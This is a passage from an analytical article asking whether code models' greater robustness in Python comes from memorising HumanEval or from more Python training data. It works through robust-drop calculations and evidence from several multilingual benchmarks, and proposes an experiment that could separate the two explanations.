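Python looks far steadier here, as it would if models had memorised the Python problems, but much of the gap probably comes from how the two teams ran their tests. Wang and colleagues switched off randomness. Rabbi and colleagues say they did too, but they also report a temperature of 0.2, which leaves some randomness, and note that identical prompts could still produce different programs.

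When outputs are sampled randomly, a model can fail the five-out-of-five rule even if the prompt never changes. If it solves a problem in 90% of attempts, it gets all five attempts right 59% of the time (0.9^5). Its robust drop is then 34% without any perturbation.

The problem is clearest when the description is put into the past tense, because this change hardly affects the meaning and produces the same text every time. For Python, Wang and colleagues required one success per problem, and the four models' robust drops ranged from −6% to 12% (a negative drop means that the score rose). For the other languages, Rabbi and colleagues required five successes, and the drops ranged from 39% to 100%. A change of tense seems unlikely to do so much more harm in Java than in Python.

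Rabbi and colleagues also report results under a looser rule, which requires only three successes out of five. Under this rule, the larger CodeGen's drops from description changes shrink from 66 to 25% in Java, from 50 to 16% in C++ and from 63 to 33% in JavaScript. The model's 28% drop in Python then no longer stands out, although it comes from a stricter rule and slightly weaker tests. The two studies are therefore very weak evidence that Python is more stable, let alone that familiarity makes it so.

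Rabbi and colleagues don't make that claim either. In their section on threats to validity, they mention that the dataset is "a public benchmark" outside their control but don't discuss whether the models had trained on it. They list other limits there, such as the small, self-contained tasks and the lack of closed models.

### How recall changes the robust drop

A calculation shows how familiarity could affect a comparison between languages. Suppose a model would solve 60% of the problems without memorisation, and a perturbation lowers that rate by 30%, to 42%. Now suppose it has memorised working solutions to half of the problems, regardless of difficulty. Its score on the original problems is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%.

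The model scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 71% if it still recognises every memorised problem after the perturbation, and 42% if it recognises none of them and has to solve every problem.

| | Original | Perturbed | Robust drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memorised problems | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| Half memorised, recall survives | 80% | 71% | 11% |
| Half memorised, recall fails | 80% | 42% | 48% |

The same amount of memorisation can therefore cut the robust drop to about a third of its true size or raise it by more than half. The original score follows the earlier formula, q + m(1 − q), where q is the model's ability without memorisation and m the share of problems it has memorised. If q′ is its ability on the perturbed prompts and r the share of memorised problems it still recalls, then

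perturbed score = q′ + rm(1 − q′)

In this example, the two effects cancel when r is about 0.48, meaning that recall survives for about half of the memorised problems. The robust drop is then 30%, the same as without memorisation, so a normal-looking drop doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorised the test.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether models can still recall a solution when the problem is reworded. CodeLlama gained 45 points on HumanEval after training on rewritten versions of the problems, so a model can use a solution it has seen even when the problem has changed by much more than a typo. But when Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models on many copies of a maths test, the gains vanished once they reworded the questions. The kind of perturbation probably matters too, because an extra blank line leaves almost all of the familiar text in place, while a new function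 name removes one of the best clues to which problem it is.

The models that Wang and colleagues tested are unlikely to show either effect, because they solved too little of HumanEval to have memorised much of it. ERNIE and MiMo, the two base models that recited most of the benchmark, are much more likely to show one.

### Scores near 100%

High scores can also make a language look stable. Suppose a perturbation halves a model's odds of solving a problem in any language. If the model solves 95% of problems in Python, its odds fall from 19 to 9.5 and its score falls to 90.5%, a robust drop of about 5%. If it solves 85% in Go, its score falls to about 74%, a robust drop of 13%. Python looks more than twice as stable even though the perturbation halved the odds in both languages.

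Inflation and greater skill in Python can each produce this pattern by raising the Python score, so a robust drop is easier to interpret when the two languages start from similar scores.

Memorisation can also change the robust drop less when a model's score is high. Suppose the model that falls from 95% to 90.5% has also memorised half of the problems. Its robust drop would then be about 2% if recall survives and 7% if it fails, instead of 5%. Either change is about four HumanEval problems, which is well within chance for a single model.

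### More Python in the training data

Models may also be more stable in Python because it is more familiar to them. The best evidence comes from problems unrelated to HumanEval. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tests 24 models on the contest problems from LiveCodeBench, using the same problems in 12 languages. Every program reads its input as plain text and prints its answer, so the same tests work in every language. The table gives pass@1 for three of the models on problems published from February to May 2025.

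| Model | Python | C++ | Java | JavaScript | Go | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 70.5% | 69.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 74.0% | 75.8% | 73.9% | 67.0% | 56.7% | 47.7% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 10.8% | 11.5% | 2.8% |

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B does about equally well in all six languages. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solves almost two thirds of the problems in Python and almost none in Rust. Recalling HumanEval solutions can't explain that gap, because HumanEval isn't part of this test. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's lack of explicit training in several languages.

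Some models' training data may include these problems. Multi-LCB lists an approximate training cut-off of 5 August 2025 for GPT-OSS, after the last problem appeared. GPT-OSS was released that same day, so its real cut-off must have been earlier. The paper lists no cut-off for the Nvidia model. The Qwen3 model's results are easier to interpret because its cut-off was in October 2024. It scores slightly higher in C++ than in Python but 26 points lower in Rust.

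Across all 24 models, the average score was 48% in Python, about 44% in Java and C++, and below 29% in Scala. Part of this gap comes from the demands of each language rather than problem-solving. Models made more type errors in compiled languages, and their programs crashed more often while reading the input in Java, C# and Go. Rabbi and colleagues suggest a similar reason for differences in robustness. Java and C++ check types before a program runs, so a small mistake can stop it from compiling, whereas JavaScript allows more small mistakes. Python does too, so it could look more stable than C++ even if no model had seen HumanEval.

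Changing only the mix of languages in the training data can also change the gaps between their scores. In *Measuring the Impact of Programming Language Distribution*, Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues (2023) introduced BabelCode, a system for running the same tests in many languages. They trained models on code in 14 languages, once in its natural proportions and once in a more even mix. In relative terms, the even mix raised scores by about 66% in languages with little training code and lowered them by about 13% in languages with plenty of it.

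Neither study measured robust drop, so they support this explanation only indirectly. They show that models can be much better at Python without having memorised a Python test, and a higher score usually means a smaller robust drop. Popular benchmarks may still have contributed, because developers who watch HumanEval and other Python tests have a reason to train mostly on Python. If they do, HumanEval's popularity has helped to create a real gap in skill.

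### Whether leaks differ by language

Familiarity can favour Python only if models are more familiar with the Python versions of the problems than with the others. Ivanova and colleagues list "language-specific contamination" among their main findings, but their evidence for it is weak. Their main chart shows higher scores on older problems, but it averages all 12 languages. In an appendix that charts each language separately, they write that scores decline on newer problems in every language, which suggests "systematic factors rather than language-specific issues". They also acknowledge that the contest problems may have become harder.

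Their tables allow a rough check. Every language has the same problems, so any rise in difficulty should affect them all. If Python solutions had leaked more than others, Python scores should fall more than other languages' scores from the full set of 1,055 problems to the recent ones. The next table averages the scores of the nine Qwen3 models with a listed cut-off of October 2024.

| Language | All problems | February to May 2025 | Fall (points) | Share of score lost |
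|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 71.9% | 54.7% | 17.3 | 24% |
| Java | 67.7% | 51.6% | 16.1 | 24% |
| C++ | 67.4% | 52.4% | 15.0 | 22% |
| JavaScript | 57.5% | 44.1% | 13.4 | 23% |
| Rust | 50.3% | 38.0% | 12.3 | 24% |

Python loses the most points, but all five languages lose almost the same share of their scores. Python's drop would also be the largest if measured in odds, so Python solutions may have leaked slightly more, but the table shows no clear sign of it. The check would also miss leaked Python solutions that raise scores in other languages too. Contest problems are a poor guide to HumanEval here because contestants post solutions in many languages, while HumanEval's original solutions are all in Python.

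In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched training data for items from 83 software engineering benchmarks. On average, 4.8% of the items in Python benchmarks had leaked, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. This order fits the idea that familiarity favours Python, but the benchmarks differ between languages, so the averages don't compare the same problems.

Leaks of that size would also have little effect. If a model with a true ability of 60% had memorised 4.8% of a test, its score would rise by about 2 points. A true robust drop of 30% would then appear as 28% if the model could still recall the memorised answers after the prompts were perturbed, or 32% if it could not. Familiarity could explain a large gap between languages only for models that have memorised much more of the test, as ERNIE has.

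Translations such as HumanEval-X have also spread HumanEval's problems beyond Python. HumanEval-Java, a benchmark for automatic bug repair, consists of Java versions with bugs added. A recent model's Java score therefore can't be used as a measure of performance without exposure to the problems.

### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers could separate familiarity from skill by measuring the robust drop in two languages, on both HumanEval and new problems. The new problems should be short functions in HumanEval's format, translated the same way and published after the model's training cut-off. The table uses invented figures to show the results expected under each explanation.

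| If Python looks steadier because of | Python, HumanEval | Java, HumanEval | Python, new problems | Java, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiarity with HumanEval | 12% | 25% | 25% | 26% |
| greater skill in Python | 12% | 25% | 13% | 26% |

On HumanEval, Python's robust drop is 13 points smaller than Java's in both rows. If familiarity is the cause, that advantage will nearly disappear on new problems, but it will remain if the model is simply better at Python.

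The new problems should be about as hard as HumanEval, because the robust drop also depends on the starting score. The researchers should either switch off randomness or also run the unchanged prompts five times and apply the same rule, so that random failures don't count as an effect of the perturbation. The contest problems in Multi-LCB wouldn't work as the new set, because they are much harder than HumanEval and require whole programs, so there is no given function name to perturb.

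Chance affects this result more than an ordinary comparison because the result combines eight scores. The change in Python's advantage has a standard error of about 8 points, assuming 164 problems in each set, one perturbed version of each problem, original scores near 80% and independence among the four robust drops. Even the 12-point change in the first row could therefore be due to chance. Testing several versions of each problem and writing more new problems would both reduce the error.

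Comparing two models with very different exposure, such as ERNIE and Hy3, would make the test stronger. If Python's advantage shrank on new problems for ERNIE but not for Hy3, familiarity would be the likely cause. If the advantage stayed about the same for both, greater skill in Python would be the more likely cause, although ERNIE could also produce that result if it carries its memorised Python solutions over to Java.
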